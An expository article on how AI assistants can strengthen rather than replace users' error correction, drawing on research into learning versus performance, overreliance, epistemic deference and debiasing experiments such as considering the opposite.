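# Designing AI assistants that strengthen rather than replace users' own error correction

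## What it means to strengthen a user's error correction

People often use AI assistants to check their work. An assistant can simply correct the mistakes, but designers can also try to build one that helps people get better at finding and fixing mistakes on their own. Researchers in education, psychology and human-computer interaction have proposed several ways to do this, from tutors that reply with questions to interfaces that hide the AI's answer until people have entered their own. It is hard to judge whether any of these works, because people can do far better while using an assistant but no better, or even worse, once they stop using it.

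Suppose a café owner has a receipt for £240, including 20% sales tax, and wants to know the price before tax. She subtracts 20% of £240, which is £48, and gets £192. Then she asks an assistant to check her working. Her answer is wrong because the seller added 20% to the price before tax, so that price is £240 divided by 1.2, or £200.

The assistant might reply with the right figure and a corrected version of her working. It might say only that the mistake is in the line where she takes 20% of £240. Or it might ask what she gets if she adds 20% to £192. (She gets £230.40, not £240, and has to work out why.) All three replies are accurate and lead to £200 if she follows them through, but they leave her different amounts of work. If she gets the corrected version, she only has to copy it. If she is told which line is wrong, she still has to fix it. If she is asked the question, she has to find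 the mistake as well, and she also sees a check, putting the tax back on, that she could use on the next receipt, though she may not.

People who grade AI tutors already separate these parts of a reply. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) proposed eight dimensions for judging a tutor's response to a student's mistake in mathematics. Four apply to the café owner's case: whether the reply recognises the mistake, locates it, reveals the final answer, and offers guidance such as a hint. Under their scheme, a good reply does all of these except reveal the answer. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) applies the same four dimensions to AI tutors in a programming course.

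Under this scheme, a tutor gets credit for pointing to the faulty line, but not every teacher would agree with that. The University of Virginia advises teaching assistants not even to hint at which part of a faulty program a student should look at, since the assistants are "teaching them how to locate their own bugs, not debugging for them". Whether to point out the location depends on what the student is there to practise. A student learning fractions may do well to hear where the mistake is and spend the effort on fixing it, but the search is a large part of the skill for a student learning to find mistakes.

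### The steps of error correction

Error correction means noticing that a judgment or answer may be wrong, finding the fault, and replacing the judgment or answer with a better one. Programmers similarly distinguish testing, which shows that a program contains an error, from debugging, which finds and removes it. A person also needs some sense of how sure to be, to decide whether looking for an error is worth the effort and when to stop.

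Correcting an error starts with suspecting one, a step that is easy to overlook. *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) reports that people solving statistics problems most often caught their own errors by noticing that a calculation had produced an extreme value. The café owner's £192 is a plausible price before tax, so nothing prompts her to recheck it unless she has a habit of checking. When she hands her working to an assistant, the assistant supplies the suspicion, even if it only asks a question, because she can infer from the question that something is wrong. A fair test of whether she can correct errors alone would have to mix wrong answers that nobody has flagged with right ones.

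A user can also locate an error without repairing it, or repair it without locating it. She might see that the £48 is the problem but not know what to replace it with, because the repair depends on knowing what the 20% is a percentage of. Or she might start again by another method, arrive at £200, and never learn what was wrong with her first attempt.

Psychological research on how sure people are of their decisions goes by two names, confidence and error monitoring. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) review both in *Metacognition in human decision-making*. Researchers studying confidence ask people how likely it is that they were right, while those studying error monitoring ask how likely it is that they were wrong. The two judgments seem closely related, but researchers have mostly studied confidence with hard perceptual tasks, in which people are often unsure and seldom certain of a mistake,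 and error monitoring with easy tasks under time pressure, in which people usually know at once that they have made one. Yeung and Summerfield doubt how far findings from such brief, separate decisions apply to longer activities with shifting goals, which make up most of what people bring to an assistant.

### Performance with and without the assistant

Aided performance is how well a person does while the assistant is available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does later, on new problems, without it. The problems have to be new because a good score on old ones may only show that the person remembers the answers.

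Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, distinguished the "person-solo" from the "person-plus", a person together with the notes, tools and colleagues within reach. Perkins also drew on an earlier contrast between effects *with* a technology, which amplify what people can do while they use it, and effects *of* it, which remain when they work without it. Perkins did not think unaided performance should take priority, and complained that schools wage a "persistent campaign to make the person-plus a person-solo". An engineer designs a bridge with tables of materials and drafting software, and it would be odd to judge the engineer's competence without them. This is a reasonable objection to measuring only unaided performance. But Perkins accepted that handing decisions to one's surroundings works only as well as the support is wise, and that learners need a chance at some point to develop whatever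 decision-making the task requires. Error correction adds another difficulty, because the assistant may itself be wrong, and users need their own ability to spot errors to judge its output.

The mathematical biologist David Krakauer classifies tools by how they affect people's abilities once the tools are gone. *Cognitive Artifacts*, from the Psychology of Technology Institute, reports that he calls an abacus "complementary" because people can internalise it and calculate better afterwards, and a calculator "competitive" because it helps people while they use it but leaves them worse off without it. John Danaher, in an essay carried by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, attributes the difference to the algorithm. He argues that a calculator hides its method, so people who lose the calculator cannot reconstruct the method in their heads. A chat assistant can work in either way.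 The same program can give the café owner the figure £200 or ask her a question about £192, depending on how its makers set it up and what she asks for.

Overreliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour on a single occasion rather than a feeling of trust. They distinguish it from overdependence, the longer-run pattern of substituting the machine's processes for one's own judgment. They also count unwise delegation as overreliance, but the narrower meaning, accepting wrong output, is easier to measure. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting advice that is correct. Someone who rejects all of an assistant's advice avoids overreliance but gains nothing from the assistant, which is why Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate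 Reliance*, tie appropriate reliance to discrimination, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

Answer offloading is asking the assistant for the complete answer instead of help in finding it. The term comes from *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), which sorts what people request into four levels: nothing, guidance, an intermediate result, and the complete answer. The café owner could ask how to take tax out of a total, how much of the £240 is tax, or what the price was before tax. Only the last is answer offloading. People can offload answers even to an assistant that never errs, so a design that fixes overreliance may do nothing to reduce offloading. Better models give people fewer wrong outputs to accept, but they don't remove this problem either.

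To find out how an assistant affects unaided performance, researchers need a removal test, which measures how well people perform after the assistant is taken away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, use a simple version in which the assistant disappears without warning and everyone then works on the same few problems. Researchers also need a no-AI control group that practises on the same problems for the same time without an assistant. How long to wait before the test is a matter of judgment. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing what people retain from AI-assisted fact-checking, suggests waiting perhaps one or two weeks so that researchers don't mistake a short-lived effect for a lasting one. Trattner also asks researchers to state which other resources, such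 as ordinary web search, people may still use, because working with a search engine is a different ability from working with nothing.

### Replacing, preserving and strengthening

Write *U* for the average unaided performance of people who practised with an assistant, and *C* for the average of the no-AI control on the same removal test. Then:

- the design **replaces** error correction if *U* is lower than *C*;
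- it **preserves** error correction if *U* equals *C*;
- it **strengthens** error correction if *U* is higher than *C*.

The comparison is fair only if researchers assign the assistant at random. Otherwise, the people who chose to use it may already have differed from those who didn't.

In an invented example, four groups of people check calculations for mistakes, and each group initially gets 60% right. One group then practises without AI and reaches 66%. The other three practise with assistants A, B and C respectively, and each gets 90% right while its assistant is available. The researchers then remove the assistants.

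| Group | Start | During practice with AI | Alone afterwards | Change from own start | Difference from control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI control | 60% | – | 66% | +6 | – | – |
| Assistant A | 60% | 90% | 58% | −2 | −8 | Replaces |
| Assistant B | 60% | 90% | 66% | +6 | 0 | Preserves |
| Assistant C | 60% | 90% | 72% | +12 | +6 | Strengthens |

A company that measured only how well people did while using the three assistants would rate them all the same.

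Assistant B's result is the easiest to misread. Its users' unaided scores rose from 60% to 66%, but the control group gained the same six points with no assistant, so practice accounts for the whole gain. People usually get better at a task by doing it; in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who never asked for AI help still improved substantially at logic puzzles. A before-and-after study with no control group would credit assistant B with the six points. It would also double assistant C's apparent benefit, from six points to twelve, and make assistant A look nearly harmless, with a loss of two points instead of eight.

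A design can therefore replace users' error correction without making anyone worse at it. Suppose a fourth assistant left its users at 63%. They would be better than when they began, but the design would still count as replacing error correction, because the same hours without it would have taken them to 66%. Trattner points out that any score below a comparison group's shows less ability than the alternative would have produced, but is not by itself evidence of decline.

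The drop when the assistant is removed is no better a guide. Users of assistant C do better without help than any other group in the table, even though they fall from 90% to 72%. The 18-point drop measures how much the assistant was contributing, which can be a great deal even while its users are learning.

An assistant's measured benefit depends on the comparison. Trattner gives a made-up case in which people score 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it, and 60% after an unrelated activity. The assistant adds nothing compared with practice without AI, but ten points compared with no practice. Practice without AI is the stricter comparison. It suits cases where people would otherwise have done the work themselves, but understates the benefit of an assistant that gets people to attempt something they would have skipped.

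Two measured averages almost never match exactly, so "equal" needs a margin. Researchers might decide beforehand that a difference of under three points is too small to matter. They could then say that a design preserves error correction only if the whole range of plausible differences lay between −3 and +3. If a small study put the difference anywhere from −9 to +8, the result would be inconclusive. Results that are "not statistically significant" are often inconclusive in this way, and Trattner warns against reading them as equality. To show that a design strengthens or replaces error correction, the whole range should lie beyond the margin in the corresponding direction.

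### The families of designs

Socratic tutoring uses questions to guide a learner to an answer without stating it, as in the reply about adding 20% to £192. Maier and colleagues list ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode as commercial products that tend toward this approach. Debiasing training starts earlier. It teaches people about a systematic error in judgment, such as looking only for evidence that fits their beliefs, and gives them practice and feedback so that they avoid it later. A consider-the-opposite prompt is much shorter. It asks people to think of reasons their current judgment might be wrong, and it targets the step of suspicion.

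A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think first, for instance by requiring their own answer before showing the AI's. *Show me the evidence* (2026) includes these functions among the remedies for overreliance that get people to weigh the evidence themselves. It also includes assistants that present evidence instead of recommending an answer. Other remedies, such as explanations and statements of how certain the model is, are meant to help people judge when the AI is reliable.

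Metacognitive feedback shows people how they have been working and what this means for their understanding. Maier and colleagues built a version in which a short note after each problem describes how the person used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in later problems. The feedback doesn't limit the assistant, so a person can still get the complete answer by asking for it.

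## What theory says about when help builds or erodes judgment

Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists found a split much like the one between aided and unaided performance, in experiments on memory and physical skills.

### Learning and performance

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review those experiments in *Learning Versus Performance*. They use "performance" for what a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, and "learning" for the lasting change, which only a later test or a new task can reveal. The two can move in opposite directions, so the group that makes the most mistakes in practice sometimes learns the most.

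Experiments on physical guidance closely parallel the use of an AI assistant. In a 1968 experiment, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some of them with another person guiding their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group remembered the skill no better than people who had only watched.

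Something similar happens with written material. Roediger and Karpicke had people read short passages on subjects such as the sun and sea otters. Some then reread the passage, while others tried to recall it without feedback. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the recall group remembered more after two days and after a week, even though they had revisited only the roughly 70% they could recall.

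Trying to answer a question can help people learn even when they get it wrong. In experiments by Kornell and colleagues, people learned loosely related word pairs such as "whale" and "mammal". When they had to guess the second word before seeing it, they almost always guessed wrong, yet they remembered the pair better later. This gives some support to interfaces that ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. Remembering a word pair is much simpler than finding a fault in a calculation, though. In a study closer to that task, people practised troubleshooting on a computer simulation of a chemical plant. Those whose practice problems varied more made more errors in practice but solved more new problems later.

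Bjork calls conditions like these "desirable difficulties". They slow people down or cause mistakes during practice but improve what people can do later. To explain them, Bjork and Bjork proposed that a memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it connects with what else a person knows. Practice adds less storage strength when retrieval strength is already high. If an assistant shows the café owner £200 as soon as she asks, the method is in front of her and she gains little. She should gain more if she first has to recall what the 20% is a percentage of.

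The theory therefore predicts that people will perform well while using an assistant that answers at once, but will later perform worse without it than if they had done the same practice without AI. The gap should widen with time, because low storage strength means faster forgetting. These predictions extend the theory well beyond the tasks it was developed from, so they need testing on people who use assistants.

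Users may not notice that they are learning less. Kornell and Bjork showed people paintings by several artists, either mixed together or one artist at a time. On a later test, people recognised the artists' styles better when the paintings had been mixed, but even after the test most of them said that seeing one artist at a time had helped more. British postal workers who spread out their typing practice also retained the skill better, but were less satisfied with their training because they felt they were falling behind. A company that chose between assistants by asking users which one taught them more could easily pick the one that taught them less.

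### How much help to give

Difficulty has no value in itself. If the café owner had never understood percentages, she could look at the £192 figure all afternoon without learning anything. Designers of computer tutors use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how much help to give and when. If a tutor gives information too early, the student misses the work that would have taught them something, but waiting too long leaves them stuck or practising a mistake.

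Complete solutions can also teach. In experiments with computer tutors, students who alternated between studying worked examples and solving problems with the tutor learned about as much as students who only solved problems, and learned more efficiently. The dilemma therefore gives no single prediction for an assistant that answers immediately. A beginner may learn faster by studying the worked solution, but someone who could have solved the problem loses the practice. Someone who copies the final answer without reading the working probably learns little, whatever their skill level.

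The same reply can be too much help for one person and too little for another, which makes it difficult for designers to choose how much help to give. Field results are also mixed. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes losses among school students and some lasting gains among customer-support workers. The assistance dilemma could fit either result, which is a weakness in the theory because it describes what a designer has to balance without specifying where the balance lies.

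### When a user's checking helps

Both theories take for granted that the skill is worth having. But if the AI is usually right, perhaps users should simply accept its answers and spend their effort elsewhere. Whether they should depends on three quantities:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right;
- *h* is the chance that the user repairs a wrong answer;
- *f* is the chance that the user overturns a right one.

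The final answer is right in two cases: the AI was right and the user left its answer alone, or the AI was wrong and the user repaired it. Adding the two gives

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

The AI alone scores *a*. Subtracting that leaves (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*, which is the share of answers the user rescues minus the share the user spoils. Checking improves accuracy only if this is positive, that is, if

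*f* < *h*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

The table compares two assistants over 1,000 answers for a user who corrects half of the wrong answers (*h* = 0.5) and overturns 2% of the right ones (*f* = 0.02).

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the user repairs | 50 | 5 |
| Right answers the user overturns | 18 | about 20 |
| Right answers after checking | 932 | about 975 |
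| Right answers from the AI alone | 900 | 990 |

With the first assistant, joint accuracy is 0.932 and checking helps. With the second, joint accuracy is 0.975 but would be higher if the user stopped checking. The user is equally skilled in both cases, but the second assistant makes fewer mistakes for the user to fix and gives more right answers that the user might wrongly change. For this user, checking stops improving accuracy once the AI is right about 96% of the time.

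Making the user more suspicious doesn't solve this. Suppose a warning doubled both rates, so that the user repaired every wrong answer but overturned 4% of the right ones. With the 99% assistant, joint accuracy would fall further, to about 0.960. The user improves on the assistant's accuracy only if the ratio of *h* to *f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). At 90% accuracy, the user must be more than 9 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to overturn a right one; at 99%, more than 99 times. The user in the example is 25 times as likely, which is enough at 90% but not at 99%. To improve on a very accurate assistant, people need to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a design that only teaches them to distrust AI will make their answers worse.

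Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher who defends deference, gives an example of doubt with no discrimination. People try to predict the next color of a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats and pigeons in similar experiments end up choosing the more common option every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green only 75% of the time, and if their red guesses are unrelated to when red appears, they are right just 62.5% of the time. In the formula, "always green" stands for the AI's answer, and both *h* and *f* are 0.25.

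Professionals make a similar mistake. *Esoteric Reliabilism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2019) draws on research into simple statistical rules that predict things such as a patient's diagnosis or whether a borrower will repay. In nearly 100 comparisons, the rules almost always matched or beat the professionals. Yet people who can override such a rule often do so too much. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after an imaginary rule that predicts how often someone goes to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the rule, but people find such exceptions far more often than they occur. Sieck and Arkes traced this to overconfidence. They reduced the overconfidence by having people estimate how well calibrated they were, look at graphs of how well they had actually done, and answer questions about the graphs.

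Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that such thorough feedback is practical in ordinary life, where nobody has a record of a person's past judgments. An assistant could keep part of that record by logging which of its answers a user changed, but it would still have to find out which answers were right.

The formula leaves out the time users spend checking. It counts a right answer as overturned only if the user changes it, so a user can suspect many right answers, look them up and keep them without losing accuracy. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If missing a wrong drug dose does ten times the harm of changing a right one, the limit on *f* is ten times higher, and the 2% user's changes do more good than harm even with the 99% assistant.

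Accuracy also varies by type of question. An assistant that is right 99% of the time overall might be right only 80% of the time on unusual questions, where the limit on *f* rises to 12.5%. Users can check the assistant where it is weak and defer elsewhere only if they know where it is weak. In an experiment that Tsipursky describes, consultants using AI did better than colleagues without it on 18 tasks within the AI's abilities, but were less likely to solve a problem that the researchers had chosen to be outside those abilities.

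### Deferring to an authority

Philosophers have debated deference mostly with human experts in mind. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief in a claim "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it, which philosophers call preemption (Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). On this view, the café owner should treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to get the truth by believing that person than by working it out herself. According to Baril's review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI assistant could presumably qualify.

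The argument for preemption, which goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, rests on track records. If the café owner is right about tax 80% of the time and her accountant 95% of the time, she can match the accountant's record by always adopting the accountant's view. If she keeps weighing her own opinion against it, she will sometimes reject a correct answer. Preemption sets *h* and *f* to zero in the formula, so joint accuracy equals *a*. This is the better policy for anyone whose *f* is above the limit, but it discards useful knowledge if *f* is below it.

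Jäger rejects preemption as a general rule, partly because authorities don't know everything. He retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but he may have had good reasons that the instructor didn't know. Users of an assistant are often in the trainee's position, because they know things they haven't typed in. If some of the items on the café owner's receipt carried no sales tax, £200 is the wrong answer, and only she can notice.

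Katherine Dormandy makes a related point with probabilities. If an authority believes a claim, a person's separate good reason to believe it makes the claim more probable than the authority's belief does alone. This is correct, but it assumes that people give their own reasons the right weight, and research on overconfidence suggests that people often give their own reasons too much weight.

Neither critics nor defenders of preemption need an absolute rule. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (Lackey, 2016) concludes that people should not adopt a general policy of either replacing their own reasons with an authority's view or adding that view to them. Some other critics of Zagzebski accept preemption when a person knows nothing about the subject and the authority is known to be highly reliable. *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* (Hexsel) defends a narrower version of preemption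 that lets people disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases. The arithmetic supports this middle ground, since whether to defer depends on the person, the assistant and the question.

Another objection to deference is that it can deliver true beliefs without understanding. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority", who may not know the answer but can introduce people to new reasons and help them see how their existing ones fit together. Teachers usually want a pupil who made a mistake to understand why it was one, and the pupil can't do that by swapping a wrong answer for the teacher's. Socratic tutoring also aims at understanding, so a comparison that counts only correct answers may miss much of its benefit.

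### Imposing friction on people who don't want it

Jackson (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology*, defines epistemic paternalism as interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good, which roughly means giving them truer or better-justified beliefs. Courts do this when they keep evidence of a defendant's past crimes from a jury. Designers would also do this if they thought users deferred too much and made the assistant hide its answer until users had entered their own, even though many would rather not. A learning mode that people switch on for themselves doesn't fit the definition, because they have consented.

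Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that interfering with people's reasoning for their own good is sometimes justified. People overestimate how well they reason, so they see why others need help but not why they do, and they won't take it up voluntarily. This seems to favour adding friction by default, since the users who most need to stop and think may be the least likely to turn on a feature that makes them do it.

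But overconfidence also leads people to overturn right answers. If an assistant were right 99% of the time, a paternalist who cared only about today's accuracy might do better to make its answers harder to override. Ahlstrom-Vij also requires anyone who interferes to have good reason to think that doing so will leave someone epistemically better off and nobody worse off. Friction could fail this condition, because a pause for every user might help those who accept everything and harm those who already doubt too much. The pause is easier to defend as training, where people accept some inconvenience now for better judgment later, but then the designer needs evidence from removal tests that their judgment does improve.

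Jackson argues that paternalism is unjustified where the same evidence reasonably supports more than one conclusion, because someone who disagrees may not be mistaken. This objection applies more strongly to an assistant that selects evidence to steer people than to one that asks for their view first and lets them reach their own conclusion. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, adds that beliefs affect one another in complicated ways, so correcting one belief can distort others. For instance, someone who learned to distrust an assistant's arithmetic might start ignoring its sound advice on medicines.

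Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks whether better beliefs are valuable in themselves or because they contribute to wellbeing. If they matter because of wellbeing, a designer has to weigh their benefit against the user's time and annoyance. The café owner may have good reason to want her receipt finished before the lunch rush, and no wish to get better at percentages. An optional learning mode would respect that, but it would miss people who don't know they need practice.

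### Reasons to keep the skill

Even when deferring to AI gives more accurate answers today, there are reasons to keep people able to correct errors. Some of these reasons weaken as AI improves.

One reason to preserve users' judgment is that they must be able to notice when the assistant fails. This reason weakens fastest on routine questions, where better models make fewer mistakes and users must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones for their checking to help. If an assistant is right 99.9% of the time, a user who corrects half its mistakes will still make the results worse overall by overturning more than about one right answer in 2,000. Users also get less practice at catching mistakes. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would get a wrong answer about every five days at 99% accuracy, but only about every fifty days at 99.9%. The reason weakens less where the user has information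 that the assistant lacks, or where a mistake would be very harmful.

People who share one assistant also share its errors. If five people each answer a question correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 99.1% of the time, slightly more often than a single assistant with 99% accuracy. If all five copy the assistant, they will be right only 99% of the time, and nobody will dissent when it is wrong. Better AI weakens this argument too, since it would take nine such people to match an assistant that was right 99.9% of the time. People's mistakes also aren't really independent, since many would make the café owner's mistake and take 20% off her total. A variety of views is still useful for reasons besides accuracy. Jackson points out that people who weigh evidence differently may think of explanations that others would never have considered.

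The assistant's accuracy matters less for setting goals. An assistant can correctly tell the café owner the price before tax when she needed to know whether the supplier had overcharged her. Better assistants may catch some of these mismatches by asking what she is trying to do, but she still has to recognise that she asked the wrong question.

Better AI weakens the case for human judgment least on disputed questions, especially moral and religious ones. Baril suggests that understanding one's own reasons on these questions may be part of living well, so a person could lose something by deferring even to a wise authority. An assistant can still help by finding arguments or exposing a contradiction. But where people disagree about what counts as a right answer, they can't agree on a value for *a*, and an assistant's high score on other questions doesn't show that people should defer to it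 on these.

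## Psychology experiments on correcting biased judgment without AI

Long before AI chatbots existed, psychologists were trying to make people better at catching their own errors, especially biases, which are errors that lean in a predictable direction. Designers of AI assistants have borrowed the consider-the-opposite prompt and debiasing training from this work, and cognitive forcing from medicine. Participants in these experiments had no AI assistant, but not every result measures unaided performance, because a prompt is also a form of help and researchers usually tested people right after giving one.

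### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities at odds with what they currently believe, a failure Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier. If so, asking people to be fair won't help much, because most think they already are, and the request doesn't tell them what to do differently.

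The first experiment was about how people take in new evidence on a social issue. It built on a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposing results, and both sides reported being more convinced of their views than before. Considering the opposite here means, for example, that a supporter who reads a study favouring the death penalty asks whether its methods would seem as sound if the result had gone the other way. The second experiment was about how people test an impression of someone's personality. People who want to know whether a new acquaintance is outgoing tend to ask about parties and seldom ask questions that would reveal a quiet side.

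Lord and colleagues got people to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The fairness instruction made it more obvious what the researchers wanted, so a wish to please them can't easily explain the difference.

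*I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out that the researchers in the 1979 study asked people how far their attitudes had moved, but never measured the attitudes afterwards. Later studies that did measure them found no polarisation, and if anything a slight move towards the middle, so people evidently misjudge changes in their own opinions. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* likewise concludes that actual polarisation after mixed evidence occurs, but infrequently.

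### Why an objection helps

People's estimates are pulled toward numbers they have already seen, even irrelevant ones, an effect called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. People who saw 65 then estimated the share at 45% on average, and those who saw 10 estimated 25%. In another study, even experienced estate agents who inspected a house and received all the usual information about it gave valuations that differed by more than $7,000, almost 10% of its value, depending on the list price they had seen. Neither offering a prize for accuracy nor warning people about the effect and its direction removed it.

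Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, attribute this to which examples come to mind. If people are asked, for example, whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, they start by checking whether 40,000 could be right, and think of Mercedes and BMW. When they then make their own estimate, expensive cars are still the easiest to think of, so the estimate is too high. A warning fails because, unlike a request for reasons why 40,000 might be wrong, it doesn't bring cheap cars to mind.

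One experiment tested whether arguing against a suggested price reduces its influence on experts' estimates. The participants were 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade. An experimenter showed each of them a dented ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether it was worth repairing given what the car would fetch. He told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the others about 5,000. An independent expert had valued it at between 3,300 and 4,500. Half the participants had to list arguments against the experimenter's figure before giving their own, and his figure influenced their estimates less.

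A mechanic might agree with a customer's figure out of politeness, and a request for objections might just give him permission to disagree. Mussweiler and colleagues reasoned that if the content of the objections reduced the anchor's effect, people who produced more objections should be less influenced by it, a pattern politeness wouldn't explain.

In a laboratory study, they also found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, meaning that objections shift an estimate by about the same amount whichever anchor came first. Considering the opposite doesn't test whether the anchor was accurate, so a person who starts from an accurate figure and then lists reasons against it may well end up further from the truth.

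### When looking for objections backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that listing ten objections worked less well than listing two, the opposite of what we would expect if the content of the objections were what mattered. The experiments tested hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been predictable once its outcome is known. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who won, and some of these then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, all 79 students estimated how likely the winner's victory would have seemed beforehand.

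| What students knew and did | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Didn't know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew who won, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

Knowing the result added ten points, and searching for ten alternatives doubled that bias to about twenty. The students came up with nearly nine alternatives each on average, but they found it hard, giving a median difficulty rating of 6 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3 among those asked for two. Sanna and colleagues think that people take this difficulty as evidence that there are few alternatives, and so conclude that the outcome was more or less bound to happen. The harder students found the task, the more inevitable they judged the result.

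The first experiment, with 56 students, showed the same backfire. Students who did not know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance of winning. Students who knew that side had lost gave it a 45% chance after listing two ways it could have won, but only 24% after trying to list ten.

The evidence that two alternatives help is weaker. The 54% in the table wasn't significantly different from the 58% for students who listed nothing, or from the 48% for those who didn't know the outcome. With about 20 students in each group, the short list could have removed the bias or done nothing. *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007), a review co-written by two of the three researchers, reports that a few reasons reduced the bias, which is more than the experiment showed.

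Other studies in the review do support short lists. Four weeks before an exam, students were overconfident about how they would do. Listing three reasons they might fail made them as cautious as other students were five minutes before the exam, but listing twelve did not. Professional market analysts became less optimistic about a company's plan after thinking of two ways it might fail, but not after thinking of twelve.

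Schwarz and colleagues give several grounds for doubting the alternative explanation that long lists fail to convince because the later reasons, such as the tenth, are usually bad. In one experiment everyone listed five alternatives, but some people had to furrow their brows while doing it, which feels like effort, and their hindsight bias grew. When people read a list that someone else had written, longer lists persuaded them more than shorter ones, so the extra reasons can't have been worthless.

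People also stop treating difficulty as evidence if they have another explanation for it. The day before the 2000 US presidential election, participants predicted the popular vote, and in December, after Al Gore had conceded, they tried to recall their predictions. One group first listed twelve ways Gore could have won. The researchers then told them that only people with a good knowledge of politics might be able to do this, which let them blame the difficulty on their own ignorance. This group had predicted a Gore lead of 4.7 points but remembered predicting 7.5. People who had listed nothing had predicted a lead of 4.5 points but remembered predicting 0.6, so the technique reversed the direction of the error.

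The practical lesson for prompt writers is to ask people for only one or two reasons. In an experiment by Chapman and Johnson, a single reason was enough to eliminate anchoring. Another way to avoid the difficulty of thinking of reasons is to supply the objections. In Siebert and Siebert's *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, participants read about a study and then learned that it was invented. One group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, while another was given three to think about. An AI assistant could easily write such arguments, but users would then get less practice in finding them.

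### Moving to the middle is not the same as being right

Results are weaker on tasks closer to ordinary work. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Those who had considered the opposite gave it a lower score for cost (5.75 versus 6.21) and said they were less likely to use it again (68% versus 74%). Service scores hardly differed. The two differences are modest and statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

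In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, an experiment on police work, 293 participants rated the guilt of a suspect who was in fact innocent. The researchers told some to concentrate on the evidence rather than on a particular suspect, some to try to prove their beliefs wrong, and some to do both. None of these instructions made the ratings more accurate. More than 95% of participants passed the attention checks, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that a brief instruction is too weak to change someone's theory of a case, and that it may even add to people's mental load and make them fall back on intuition.

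Considering the opposite may reduce bias without improving people's reasoning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, describes two ways this could happen. People who have thought of both possibilities may split the difference between them, or the exercise may make them feel less certain, so they give answers closer to the middle of the scale. Either would reduce a bias that had pushed people to an extreme, but would also weaken a strong judgment that was correct.

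Most of these experiments provide evidence about *h* in the formula for joint accuracy, the chance that someone repairs a wrong answer, but little about *f*, the chance that they spoil a right one. Because the first impression is misleading in these experiments, any movement away from it counts as improvement. Whether the prompt teaches people to tell right answers from wrong ones depends on what they do with it. If it gets the café owner to check her figure by adding the tax back on, she will reject £192, but she would have kept £200 if that had been her figure. If it only makes her less sure of whatever figure she has, it is no better than a general warning.

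### Training that lasts beyond the session

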